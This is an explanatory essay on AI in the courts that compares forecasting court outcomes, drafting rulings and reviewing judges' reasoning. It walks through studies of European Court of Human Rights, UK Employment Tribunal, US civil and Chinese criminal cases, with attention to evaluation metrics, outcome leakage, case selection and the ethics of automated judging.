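# Predicting court decisions and reviewing legal reasoning: how the risks of AI in the courts differ

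## Forecasting a court decision, writing one and checking one

Court judgments and most of the documents behind them are text, so they have long attracted people who build software for language. Attempts to forecast decisions by calculation go back to the 1950s. Eliot (2020) recounts in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* that in 1957 a researcher named Kort gave numerical values to the facts of decided US Supreme Court cases and used them to predict the remaining ones. Outcome prediction, usually called legal judgment prediction, means producing the result of a case from a text about it. It later became the most popular task in research on language technology for law. Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues (2023) found it in 20% of the 171 papers they reviewed in *The Law and NLP*. Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, have since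 also made it practical to write whole rulings and to check other people's rulings for mistakes.

An invented case shows how the three uses differ. Anna Reid, a warehouse worker, texts her supervisor about a forklift with faulty brakes. Two weeks later the company dismisses her. Reid says the text was the reason, while the company says she was often late. Her country's law forbids employers to dismiss anyone for reporting a safety hazard. An employment tribunal, a court for workplace disputes, has to decide the case.

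### Three systems and one dispute

A month before the hearing, the company offers Reid a settlement, and her lawyer has to advise her whether to take it. The lawyer gives the first system Reid's claim and the company's reply, and the system returns a likely result. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024) sets up a similar task for the UK Employment Tribunal. A system receives the facts and claims and returns one of four labels: the claimant wins, loses, partly wins, or "other".

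A forecast is correct if it matches what the tribunal later decides. *ALARB* (2025), a set of legal reasoning tests in Arabic, counts a predicted verdict as correct only if it fully matches the court's verdict. This standard is easy to apply, but it rewards only agreement with the court. If the tribunal misreads the law and Reid loses a case she should have won, a system that forecast her loss is still marked correct. If a higher court then reverses the ruling, the test's compilers must choose which result to count.

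Forecasting, in the strict sense, uses only information available before the court decided. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that many prediction studies instead take their facts from the finished judgment, which no lawyer could have when advising a client.

The second system is used after the hearing. The judge uploads the claim, the reply, the witness statements and the transcript, and gets back a draft ruling that names the winner and gives reasons. According to the Daily Journal, some judges have used a program called Learned Hand to prepare tentative rulings. It sets out the issues, highlights the disputed facts and produces what the company calls a "first draft", which judges must review and edit. Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) reported in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial* that judges in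 California are testing an AI assistant without litigants knowing whether it is reviewing their case.

It is harder to say what counts as a correct ruling. The result can be compared with a human judge's, but the reasons are harder to check. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, observe that a document prepared for a court has no single correct version, because reasonable people disagree about strategy. Judges' reasons vary too. Two judges could both rule for Reid, one because the lateness records look unreliable and the other because the company tolerated lateness in everyone else. Some faults can still be found without a correct answer to compare against. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a GPT model for a ruling and a one-paragraph rationale, then looked for rulings that contradicted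 their own rationale. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had found three such contradictions in an earlier experiment with 31 human judges.

For the third system, suppose the judge has written the draft without help. The draft rules against Reid because the company had already decided to dismiss her when the message arrived. Shortly before signing, the judge gives the system the draft and the case file. The system returns a list of problems. The draft cites no evidence for the date of the company's decision, and it overlooks a ruling from last year in which the same tribunal treated a text message as a report. This is reasoning review, which checks existing reasons for gaps, errors and unsupported steps without proposing a verdict.

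In *The Order of Work*, the American judge Schlegel proposes a check of this type. Before finalising a draft, chambers would ask a model trained only on the court's own past opinions whether the court had faced the issue before and what it had held. The judge would still decide whether the earlier case controls. A check can also come after the judgment is final. *AR-BENCH* (2026) treats finding errors in finished judgments as a separate task from predicting judgments from facts.

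A correct answer here lists all the real flaws and no false ones. Someone with legal training has to establish that the list is accurate and complete, and the answer key will omit any flaws that no expert noticed.

It is easy to slip from checking a decision into predicting one. A court could run a forecasting system on Reid's file and warn the judge whenever the draft decision differs from the forecast. People might call that a check, but the system would only produce a rival verdict without examining the judge's reasons. Medvedeva and McBride oppose this use, along with outright decision-making by machine.

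### Facts, law and reasons

*The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial as generally having two stages. In the first, each side presents its version of events, and the judge (or in some common-law trials a jury) decides which to believe. In Reid's case, her supervisor gives one date under questioning for the company's decision to dismiss her and an email suggests another, so the tribunal has to settle on a date. What lawyers call the facts of a case are therefore partly a product of the trial. The facts section of a judgment is also selective, because the judge leaves out whatever has no bearing on the legal rules at issue.

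In the second stage the judge applies the law to those facts. The judge may consider only the violations that a party has alleged. If Reid never claims unpaid overtime, the tribunal does not award it, even if the claim would have been strong.

The next part of a judgment is the reasons, which explain how the law and facts lead to the result. Judges owe them to the public as well as to the two sides. Reid needs to know why she lost in order to decide whether to appeal, and other employers and workers need to know what the law requires of them. Medvedeva and McBride add that a legal explanation must link the facts and the law to the conclusion. A list of the words that most influenced a program's output, which some prediction systems offer as their explanation, does not do this.

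On appeal, a higher court typically accepts the facts as the first court found them and reconsiders only the legal arguments. Suppose the tribunal rules that a text message is too informal to count as a report, and the appeal court disagrees. In a common-law country such as England, the United States, Australia or India, that ruling helps Reid and also sets a precedent, which lower courts must follow in similar cases. Parliament never specified whether a text message counts as a report, so the appeal court has settled the question. In this way, common-law judges make law while deciding disputes. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, past cases carry some weight but do not bind courts in the same way.

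Higher courts also overturn or narrow earlier decisions, so a system may find a case that closely resembles Reid's but no longer reflects the law.

### Who is using it, and for what

The same forecast can be harmless or troubling depending on who uses it. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of legal AI by who the user is and whether the work is a task or a judgment. Tasks include document review, legal research and drafting, while judgments are conclusions, determinations or decisions. Each combination of user and type of work has its own risks.

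| User | Legal tasks | Legal judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Reviewing documents, finding and summarising legal material, drafting basic documents. Risk: the user cannot assess the output | Assessing liability and the prospects of a lawsuit. Risk: errors that create liability, false reliance |
| Lawyer | Reviewing documents, finding and summarising legal material, drafting contracts and briefs. Risk: over-reliance, loss of skill | Assessing liability and the prospects of a lawsuit. Risk: errors of judgment, neglect of values |
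| Judge | Finding and summarising legal material, drafting opinions. Risk: over-reliance, loss of skill | Determining civil or criminal liability. Risk: errors of judgment, weaker deliberation |

The forecasting system helps people judge whether Reid's claim is worth pursuing. Her lawyer can compare the forecast with what they know about the witnesses and give it less weight. If Reid uses the system alone, she doesn't have that knowledge and might drop a good claim. If a judge reads the forecast before deciding, it belongs in the bottom right cell of the grid, because it then bears on liability itself.

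Drafting an opinion is hard to classify. The grid lists it as a task, which is correct if the judge first decides that Reid wins and then asks for a text to that effect. But a system that chooses the winner as it drafts is also making a judgment. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a Korean test of language models on court work, usefully distinguishes assistance, which gives the judge facts, legal doctrine or an account of the evidence, from substitution, which makes a determination that belongs to the judge. The test calls this fault "adjudicative overreach".

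Checking has no entry of its own, although Koenecke and colleagues note that AI can verify human work and humans can verify AI's. Looking up last year's ruling on text messages is plainly a task, but telling the judge that the evidence does not support a finding is closer to a judgment, even if it does not decide the verdict.

Koenecke and colleagues see the most promise in lawyers' use of AI, because lawyers can evaluate what a model produces and must answer for it to clients and judges. The public lacks the training to evaluate it. Judges have that training, but Koenecke and colleagues are wary of judges using AI even for research and summaries, because sifting the material may be part of how a judge comes to a considered view. They base this on an argument about how judging works, and offer no experiment to show that judges who skip the sifting decide worse.

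Judges nonetheless use AI mostly for research. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025 and got 112 responses. Of the 110 who answered the question on uses, 30.0% reported legal research and 15.5% document review. Only 1.8% used AI to draft documents filed in cases, 4.5% to inform decisions and 1.8% to make them. Each 1.8% figure represents just two judges, and judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply.

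### How to score a prediction

Suppose a human rights court has decided 100 cases and found a violation in 77. A model that always answers "violation" has an accuracy, or share of correct answers, of 77%. This is the majority baseline, the accuracy reached by always giving the most common outcome. A model's accuracy means little unless it is higher than this baseline.

Two further measures, precision and recall, apply to one outcome at a time. Precision is the share of a model's answers giving that outcome that are right. Recall is the share of cases with that outcome that the model identifies. The F1-score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

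| Outcome | Actual cases | Model's answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 77 | 100 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| No violation | 23 | 0 | 0 (by convention) | 0 | 0 |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1-scores for each outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. For the baseline, it is (0.87 + 0) ÷ 2, or about 0.44. A model that gets 60 of the 77 violations and 15 of the other 23 cases right has an accuracy of 75%, below the baseline, but a macro-F1 of about 0.69. This model is far more useful to a government lawyer who needs to know which cases the state might win.

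Real results need the same comparison. Eliot describes a model by Katz and colleagues that correctly predicted 70.2% of US Supreme Court case outcomes over nearly two centuries, using only data from before each decision. Over the most recent century it beat an optimised baseline by nearly 5%, and that margin is a better measure of what the model had learned than its overall accuracy.

Precision and recall are also useful for evaluating a checking system. A checker that flags every sentence in Reid's judgment would have perfect recall but be useless, because nearly all its warnings would be false. None of these scores measures whether a ruling's reasons are good.

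Even a good score can mislead, for two reasons. The first is leakage, which is information in a model's input that gives away the outcome and would not have existed before the decision, such as a remark in the judgment that the tribunal found Reid's evidence unconvincing. The second is automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Good prose may make this bias worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that expert graders of AI answers to a Polish legal qualification exam feared that "deceptive fluency" would lead inexperienced practitioners to accept flawed arguments.

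### Two claims

Much of the debate concerns two claims. The first is that predicting outcomes, or writing rulings, carries more ethical risk than supporting legal professionals. Valvoda and colleagues argue for a version of this claim, largely because common-law judges, unlike lawyers, make law. Similarly, the most common ethical point in the interviews and literature review in *Towards A Structured Overview of Use Cases for Natural Language Processing* (2024) was that legal technology should assist people and leave final decisions to them. Mahari and colleagues warn that biased automated judgments would harm litigants and erode trust in the courts, but they accept that prediction might help with small disputes that would otherwise never reach a judge, or expose bias in past decisions.

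Prediction and support overlap, which is a problem for the claim. Reid's lawyer, for example, uses a forecast as support. If the danger comes from a judge's reliance on the output, who uses the output matters more than the technique that produced it, and a summary that a judge trusts too much could do more damage than a forecast that a lawyer distrusts.

The second claim is that models should review reasoning and leave verdicts alone. Part of its appeal is that the judge must do the thinking first. In *The thinking judge cannot be automated*, Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, insists that judges personally read the key pleadings and evidence and write the essential parts of their decisions. Not every judge would go so far. In *AI in Chambers*, Schlegel (2025) accepts help with the writing provided that the judge checks every citation and takes responsibility for every conclusion. He writes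 that a tool "cannot decide for us".

However, a system that only reviews legal reasoning can still do harm if it is inaccurate. If it misses the undated decision in Reid's case, she is left with a bad judgment and the judge is falsely reassured. If it raises ten groundless objections, it may lead the judge to abandon a sound ruling, even though it never proposed a verdict.

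## Predicting human rights and employment rulings from published judgments

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments suit outcome prediction well because the Court publishes them online, divides them into standard sections and ends each with a finding of violation or no violation. Medvedeva and McBride counted at least 27 papers that try to predict its decisions. Researchers have also studied the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes like Anna Reid's. For both courts, they have mostly had to work with published judgments, which the judges wrote after deciding the case.

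### Word patterns in 584 Strasbourg cases

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) was the first systematic attempt to predict the Court's decisions from text alone. The study used 584 cases: 250 about torture and inhuman treatment (Article 3 of the Convention), 80 about fair trials (Article 6) and 254 about private and family life (Article 8). The Court had found a violation in half the cases in each group, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

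The researchers removed the verdict from each judgment and counted how often the rest of the text used each of the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases. They also grouped phrases that tended to appear in the same cases into 30 "topics". Then they trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that learns a weight for every feature. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the frequencies of the phrases or topics in a case, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights, the classifier computes

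w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where b is a constant. It answers "violation" if the total is positive. No legal rule appears anywhere in the calculation.

To test the classifier, the researchers split the cases into ten parts, trained it on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The best version combined the topics with the Court's account of events. It was right in 79% of cases on average, from 75% for Article 3 to 84% for Article 6.

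Some of the weights match what lawyers know about the Court. A topic about long prison sentences counted against a violation of Article 3, and one about states that fail to enforce their own courts' judgments counted towards a violation of Article 6. The classifier's correct predictions of "no violation" of Article 3 mean less in cases where someone has died. The family's main complaint in these cases usually concerns Article 2, the right to life, and the Court tends to decide that complaint and hardly consider the secondary one under Article 3.

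The account of events was the most useful section of a judgment for prediction, giving 76% accuracy on its own, compared with 62% for the section on legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues read this as modest support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case rather than to legal rules. The support is weak because many of the judgments had no legal section. The Court also wrote the account of events, and the researchers acknowledged that the Court might have shaped it to fit the result.

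They gave three reasons to think this effect was small: the Court usually takes its facts from national courts, it has to appear impartial, and the parties seldom dispute its version. They therefore treated the published text as a "(crude) proxy" for the applications and briefs, which they could not obtain. These reasons apply better to the Strasbourg court than to an employment tribunal, which has to settle disputed facts itself.

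Aletras told Lawyer Monthly at the time that the team did not see AI replacing judges or lawyers. The paper proposed that the Court could use such a system to find likely violations and deal with them sooner. Even with this modest use, an applicant with a strong but unusual complaint waits longer if the system gives it a low score.

Three years later, Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, repeated the experiment with neural networks and about 11,500 cases. They trained their models on cases up to 2013 and tested them on 2,998 cases from 2014 to 2018. The court had found a violation in 66% of the test cases. Their best model, which adapted the early language model BERT to read long documents, reached a macro-F1 of 82.0 out of 100, compared with 71.8 for a word-counting classifier like the earlier one and 39.7 for always answering "violation".

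The model did much worse when it had to name the articles that the state had violated. Its F1-score on that task was 60.0 overall, and only 8.9 for articles with fewer than 50 training examples. Chalkidis and colleagues also replaced names and places with neutral tags, which lowered the macro-F1 by about two points and suggested that the model had made some use of them. They warned that it offers no justification that a lawyer could trust. (A 2026 test on Strasbourg free-speech cases grades the reasoning as well as the result.)

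### Three tasks under one name

Chalkidis and colleagues, like Aletras and colleagues, took their facts from finished judgments. Suppose the facts section of Reid's judgment reports that the company drafted her dismissal letter on 3 May, that she sent her text on 5 May, and that her manager had already warned her twice about lateness. Most readers would guess that she lost, even though the section never mentions the result. Nobody could have written that section a month before the hearing, because Reid claimed that the company made its decision after her text, the company replied that it had decided before, and the tribunal had not yet heard the supervisor.

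Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separate three tasks that researchers often lump together as prediction:

- *Outcome identification* finds the result in the text of a full judgment. It can help a researcher count how many eviction cases end with the tenant losing the home.
- *Outcome-based categorisation* sorts finished judgments by result, using parts that should not state it, such as the facts section. It can show which facts tend to accompany which results.
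- *Outcome forecasting* works only from earlier documents, as Reid's lawyer must.

Both Strasbourg studies attempted categorisation, but the earlier one partly performed identification. In 2021, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues reported in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that the data used by Aletras and colleagues still contained some of the Court's arguments that mentioned the outcome. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling had corrected this and extended the method to nine Convention articles, with an average accuracy of 75%. They also reached 65% using only the judges' surnames. These contain no facts about the applicant, but they may indicate the country involved, because the judge elected for that country normally sits on the case.

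Few published papers attempt to forecast rulings. In their survey of 171 papers on outcome prediction, Medvedeva and McBride found only 12 that used data suitable for forecasting, and only seven of those worked from text. Three more might qualify, but their data are private. The 12 papers report accuracies between 56% and 79%. Papers without suitable data have reported 98% for the European Court of Human Rights and 99% for French courts.

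High scores of this kind can mislead people outside research. Medvedeva and McBride describe a public website that predicts the outcome of Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases. Users enter their own claims, but the developers neither trained nor tested the system on such claims, so its score does not apply to them. A business that trusts the answer because of that score could spend money on a hopeless case or give up a good one.

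### The same cases before and after judgment

Medvedeva and colleagues measured the difference by training two sets of the same types of model and testing them on the same cases. They trained one set on the facts sections of final judgments and the other on summaries that the Court publishes for some applications when it asks the government concerned to respond, often years before judgment. These summaries contain the applicant's account and the Court's questions to the government. In each round, the researchers trained the models on earlier cases and tested them on cases decided in the following year.

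The results below are macro-F1 scores out of 100.

| Year of decision | Word-counting classifier, facts from judgment | Word-counting classifier, earlier summary | Long-document BERT, facts from judgment | Long-document BERT, earlier summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 75 | 64 | 82 | 66 |
| 2017 | 78 | 65 | 84 | 66 |
| 2018 | 78 | 66 | 83 | 67 |
| 2019 | 79 | 65 | 92 | 64 |
| 2020 | 62 | 61 | 56 | 60 |

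Medvedeva and McBride quote the fall from 92 to 64 in 2019, which is the largest in the table. BERT's score fell by 16 to 18 points in each of the three previous years, and the word-counting classifier's fell by 11 to 14 points in each year from 2016 to 2019. BERT clearly outperformed the classifier on judgments but had almost no advantage on the earlier summaries. Its advantage on judgments seems to have come largely from picking up clues to the outcome in the text.

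The pattern disappeared in 2020, when scores on the judgments fell sharply. The researchers looked for changes in the cases' length and vocabulary, the countries involved, and the Court's procedures, but found no explanation. They treated the year as an anomaly.

The forecasts look even weaker when judged by plain accuracy. In 2019, 58% of the test cases ended in a violation and the best forecasting model was right in 67%. In 2020, 67% ended in a violation and the best model was right in 65%, so answering "violation" every time would have been slightly more accurate.

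Leakage probably does not account for the whole fall. The summaries give only the applicant's side, while the facts sections also draw on the government's reply, so the models lost real information along with the hindsight. Medvedeva and colleagues did rule out text length as the explanation. When they cut the facts sections to the length of the summaries, the word-counting classifier scored about as well as before, though the shortened sections still reflected both sides of the dispute.

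Even the summaries are of limited use in practice. The Court sends only about 15–20% of applications to governments, and a person still deciding whether to apply has no summary to enter. JURI SAYS, an online system, also predicts from such summaries. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, notes that the system fluctuates a good deal in accuracy and shows a prediction only after the Court has published the judgment.

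### Giveaway phrases in employment rulings

Reid's lawyer would work from her claim form and the company's response. British researchers can rarely obtain these documents, so they cannot easily repeat the Strasbourg comparison. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, tried instead to find and remove the leakage in published judgments. Shortcut learning means that a model scores well by relying on clues that have little to do with its intended task.

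The employment study began with 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which together decided 33,158 claims. One judgment may cover unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages, each with its own result. For each claim, the prediction model received a description of a few words and a summary of the facts, typically about 80 words or word fragments long. Language models had extracted both from the judgment, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summary.

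The model had to classify each claim as "win", "loss" or "other", where "other" covers interim steps such as an order for more evidence. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims. A human expert read the full judgments for the remaining 1,128 test claims and recorded the results.

Settled and withdrawn claims count as losses in these data. If Reid accepted a generous offer and the tribunal recorded the settlement, she would appear as a losing claimant. A lawyer deciding whether to accept an offer needs data that separate settlements from losses.

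The audit focused on another word-counting classifier, which used three-word phrases and reached a macro-F1 of 62.27. Always answering "loss" would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of results as the whole collection. DeepSeek, a low-cost language model, scored 47 with no examples and 54 with five.

Two law doctoral students who specialised in employment law read the same descriptions and summaries and scored about 51. This does not show that the classifier is better at employment law, because the students were advised to spend only about a minute and a half on each claim, while the classifier had learned from more than 32,000 labelled results. *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* (Steffek, 2026) reports that in the team's earlier study of the tribunal, human experts did better than the models on wins and losses, but worse on partial wins and other results.

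Watson and colleagues then checked the test claims for leakage. At least one of the two annotators thought the text revealed the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 claims, or about a quarter. Every model except a classifier that counted single words scored higher on these claims than on the rest. That classifier could not detect most giveaways because they take several words, as in "judgment for claimant".

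The researchers then had DeepSeek examine all 5,000 three-word phrases that the main classifier used. It marked 200 of them (4%) as likely to reveal the result. For example, "claimant failed to" suggests that the claimant lost. These phrases tended to have unusually large weights in the classifier.

Finally, they changed what the classifier could see:

| Training text | Test text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
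| All phrases | All phrases | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | Only the 200 giveaways | 56.07 |
| All phrases | Giveaways removed | 60.85 |
| Giveaways removed | Giveaways removed | 61.62 |
| None (human experts) | Same summaries and descriptions | about 51 |

A classifier given only 200 phrases that give away the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", beat the human experts and came within about six points of the full model. This supports the critics of outcome prediction, because it shows that a classifier can get a respectable-looking score with almost no information about what happened at work.

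The other tests limit the criticism, because they show that the classifier used the giveaways when they were available but could do nearly as well without them. Removing the giveaways from the test text lowered its score by only 1.42 points, and retraining it without them reduced the drop to 0.65 points. If accuracy changed by the same amounts, the drops would equal about 16 and 7 of the 1,128 test claims.

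These results are compatible because a text often contains the same information more than once. A summary with the phrase "claimant failed to" may also mention a missed deadline or an absent witness, and those clues remain when the phrase is removed.

However, the remaining text is still based on the judge's account. If the tribunal found that the company decided to dismiss Reid before she sent her text, the summary may list the events in that order, without any phrase that gives away the outcome. So the audit shows that a model can make predictions without 200 particular phrases, but not that it could do so from a claim form and a response. Steffek, a member of the audit team, concludes that shortcut learning "can be remedied", but the experiment remedied only the shortcuts on the list.

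The list is also uncertain. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently classified a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the doctoral candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, little better than a coin toss. Watson and colleagues argue that a rough list is good enough because their tests need to cover many strong clues and can tolerate some mistakes.

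Mistakes in the list could still distort the results in either direction. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from" as a sign of a win, but unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of legal claim, which a worker would name on the claim form before any hearing. If such claims often succeed, a forecaster can fairly use that fact, so treating the phrase as leakage makes the giveaways seem more powerful than they are. Giveaways that DeepSeek missed have the opposite effect, because they stay in the supposedly clean text and keep the score on that text high.

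Language models can also learn a case's result in training. Tribunal judgments are public, so the training data may include the judgment or later commentary on it. Watson and colleagues warn about this, and removing phrases from the input would not prevent it.

### Forecasts from court filings

American courts keep more of the documents needed for forecasting. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) obtained 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases in 12 US states. After each document, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle. It could use everything filed up to that point, the past records of the judge and law firms, and the results of similar cases that had ended before the new one began. The researchers excluded the document that recorded the result and everything filed on or after its date.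 They trained the model on the oldest 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest.

The model gave the right answer for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always answering "settlement". It was right 97% of the time when it put the chance of a plaintiff win above 90%, and 95% of the time when it put the chance of a loss above 90%. But only about one document in twenty produced such a confident forecast.

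Accuracy depended heavily on the type of dispute. Personal injury and other tort cases were the easiest to forecast, and business, intellectual property and property disputes were the hardest. The most useful information was how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases, which is similar to how an experienced lawyer assesses a new client's problem.

More information helped less than one might expect. A simpler version of the model, which knew little beyond the area of law, the types of party and the stage of the case, was right for 58% of the documents. To see where the extra information mattered, Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy:

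H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three outcomes. The entropy H is 0 if the model gives one outcome a probability of 1, and about 1.10 if it gives all three the same probability. When the full model and the simple one disagreed, the full model was right 90% of the time in the group of documents with the lowest entropy. In the group with the highest entropy, it was right slightly less often than the simple one.

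The forecasts also did not become more certain as a case went on. Among cases of similar length, average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 from the early filings to the late ones. This may be because the law is unsettled in the hard cases or because the parties know things that never appear in the file, but Lera and colleagues could not tell which from their data.

These inputs are legitimate, but the 61% does not quite measure how well the model would predict a case for someone deciding whether to sue. Some forecasts come after a judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss, and that ruling is fair to use at that stage but unavailable at the start. Long cases also count more heavily, because each new document adds another forecast to the average. The figure cannot be compared directly with the Strasbourg scores, since the American model had to choose among three outcomes.

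### Disputes that never reach a judgment

Lera and colleagues could count settlements because they followed lawsuits from the first filing. A collection of judgments omits most settled cases, and these differ from the cases that remain. In 1984 the American scholars Priest and Klein proposed a model to explain why. Suppose Reid's claim is worth £20,000 if she wins, and a hearing would cost each side £2,000. Reid puts her chance of winning at 70%, so she expects 0.7 × £20,000 − £2,000 = £12,000 from a hearing and will not settle for less. The company puts her chance at 40%, so it expects a hearing to cost 0.4 × £20,000 + £2,000 = £10,000 and will not pay more than that to settle. They cannot agree, so the tribunal decides the case.

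If the company instead put her chance at 60%, it would pay up to £14,000, and any sum from £12,000 to £14,000 would suit both sides. In general, the case goes to a hearing when

(Reid's estimate − the company's estimate) × value of the claim > the two sides' combined costs

Disagreements this large are most likely in borderline cases, so these cases are overrepresented among judgments. Forecasting could also affect which cases reach judgment. If both sides trusted the same accurate forecast, they would usually settle, and their case would never join the judgments used to train the next model.

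The American data only partly fit this account. Settlements made up about a quarter of the documents with the clearest forecasts, more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty, and about a third of those with the highest. Many clear cases may end without a settlement because there is little to bargain over. A defendant with no defence may not respond, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. Part of the pattern follows from how uncertainty is measured, since the most uncertain forecast possible gives settlement a probability of about one third.

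The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg filters out a far larger share of cases before judgment. Aletras and colleagues report that in 2015 the Court declared inadmissible or struck out about 83,700 applications and delivered 891 judgments on the merits. They could not study the rejected applications because the Court did not report them. A person thinking of applying would therefore learn little from a model trained on judgments. The Court found a violation in about two thirds of the cases in Chalkidis and colleagues' test set, but the most likely outcome for a new application is rejection by a single judge.

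This selection also weakens the argument for legal realism. As Aletras and colleagues observe, the disputes that reach judgment may be those in which the law gives no clear answer. Judges would then have to rely on the facts, even if clear legal rules had settled most of the disputes that dropped out earlier.

In criminal law, prosecutors largely determine which cases reach court. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cases LJP Never Sees* that Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of defendants in public prosecutions since 2010. Research on Chinese criminal judgments therefore concentrates on predicting the charge and the prison term, and has few examples of people who should not have been prosecuted. Lu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which legal language models nearly always returned guilty verdicts in invented cases about innocent people.

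To fill the gap, they assembled 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors. Models had to predict whether the prosecutor had brought charges or had dropped the case for lack of evidence, because the suspect was not criminally liable, or because the offence did not merit punishment. The best of the seven models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored a macro-F1 of 72, compared with 84 when it predicted charges in court cases. The first task had four possible answers and the second had more than 200, so the scores are only roughly comparable. More worryingly, no model scored above 61 at recognising suspects who were not criminally liable, although the best score for recognising prosecutions was 93.

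Lu and colleagues also tried to remove leakage by having legal experts delete statements that gave away the outcome. For example, a statement that the evidence was sufficient would have shown that the case was not dropped for lack of evidence. But the facts still came from documents that prosecutors wrote after making their decision. Although the new collection includes people whom the court data leave out, its descriptions of them, like those in the court data, were written when the outcome was already known.

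## Predicting prison terms in China and the dispute over such research

In the Strasbourg and employment studies, a model chooses among two or three results. Researchers on Chinese criminal law have set a more ambitious task: predicting the whole outcome of a case, down to the number of months in prison. In *CAIL2018*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) released a dataset, named after the Chinese AI and Law challenge, that is used in much of this work.

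The dataset draws on 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online, where the Supreme People's Court publishes decisions from courts across the country. Keeping only judgments with a single defendant and dropping rare charges left 2,676,075 cases. A model receives a judgment's description of the facts and must predict the relevant article of the criminal law, the charge and the prison term. In one case, the correct answers are Article 234, intentional injury and 12 months.

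Like the Strasbourg studies, this research categorises finished judgments rather than forecasting decisions. The mix of cases also inflates the models' accuracy, because the ten most common charges make up 79% of the data. One neural network in the original tests did well on the common charges and reached 97.6% accuracy overall, but it missed most cases of the rare ones, so its average recall across charges was only 21.4%.

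Prison terms are harder. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Overview of CAIL2018*, describe a competition in which 202 teams submitted models. The best scores out of 100 were 90.62 for law articles, 87.91 for charges and 78.22 for prison terms. The organisers measured the error in a prison term as

d = |log(t + 1) − log(p + 1)|

where t is the real term in months and p the predicted one. A prediction gets full marks if d is at most 0.2, loses a fifth of a mark for each further step of 0.2, and gets nothing if d is above 1. The logarithm makes the error proportional, so three months matter more in a short sentence than in a long one. With natural logarithms, any prediction from 99 to 146 months gets full marks for a ten-year sentence. A model can therefore add more than two years to someone's sentence at no cost to its score.

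### An "anonymous checker" for sentences

In *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019) tried to improve on these results by predicting a separate term for each charge. They give the example of a man named Cui, who got into a fight in a bar and then bit a police officer at the station. The court gave him 12 months for creating disturbances and 12 months for obstructing public affairs.

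The researchers, from the Beijing company Gridsum and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, collected 238,749 cases of this kind. Their model receives the prosecution's accusation, as the judgment reproduces it, and one charge at a time. It turns each word into a list of numbers, h, that represents the word in its context, and multiplies those numbers by a "gate":

g = sigmoid(W[h; c] + b)

Here c represents the charge, the model learns W and b in training, and the sigmoid function keeps every gate between 0 and 1. For the charge of obstructing public affairs, the gates should keep information about the bite and suppress information about the bar fight. Three rounds of this filtering worked best. A final stage converts the remaining information into a prison term in months.

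Chen and colleagues calculated the total sentence as the average of the longest single term and the sum of all the terms, up to a limit of 240 months. For Cui, this gives (12 + 24) ÷ 2 = 18 months. They call this method a simplification of the Chinese rules on combined punishment.

The model scored 76.48 on the competition's scale, higher than any alternative the researchers tried. But it predicted the exact term for a charge only 8.92% of the time and came within 20% of it 42.61% of the time. For total sentences, the figures were 8.64% and 40.43%. Some errors arose because the accusation left out facts the court knew, such as a recent earlier conviction, which calls for a heavier sentence.

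The model also cannot predict an acquittal. The researchers took the charges from the court's result, and every prison term in the data lies between 1 and 240 months, so the model predicts only how long a convicted defendant's term will be.

Chen and colleagues did warn that a model could learn past discrimination, that judges might depend on it too much, and that mistakes could take away years of people's lives. They recommended using it only as "one anonymous checker" in the "Review Phase", when other judges check the presiding judge's decision.

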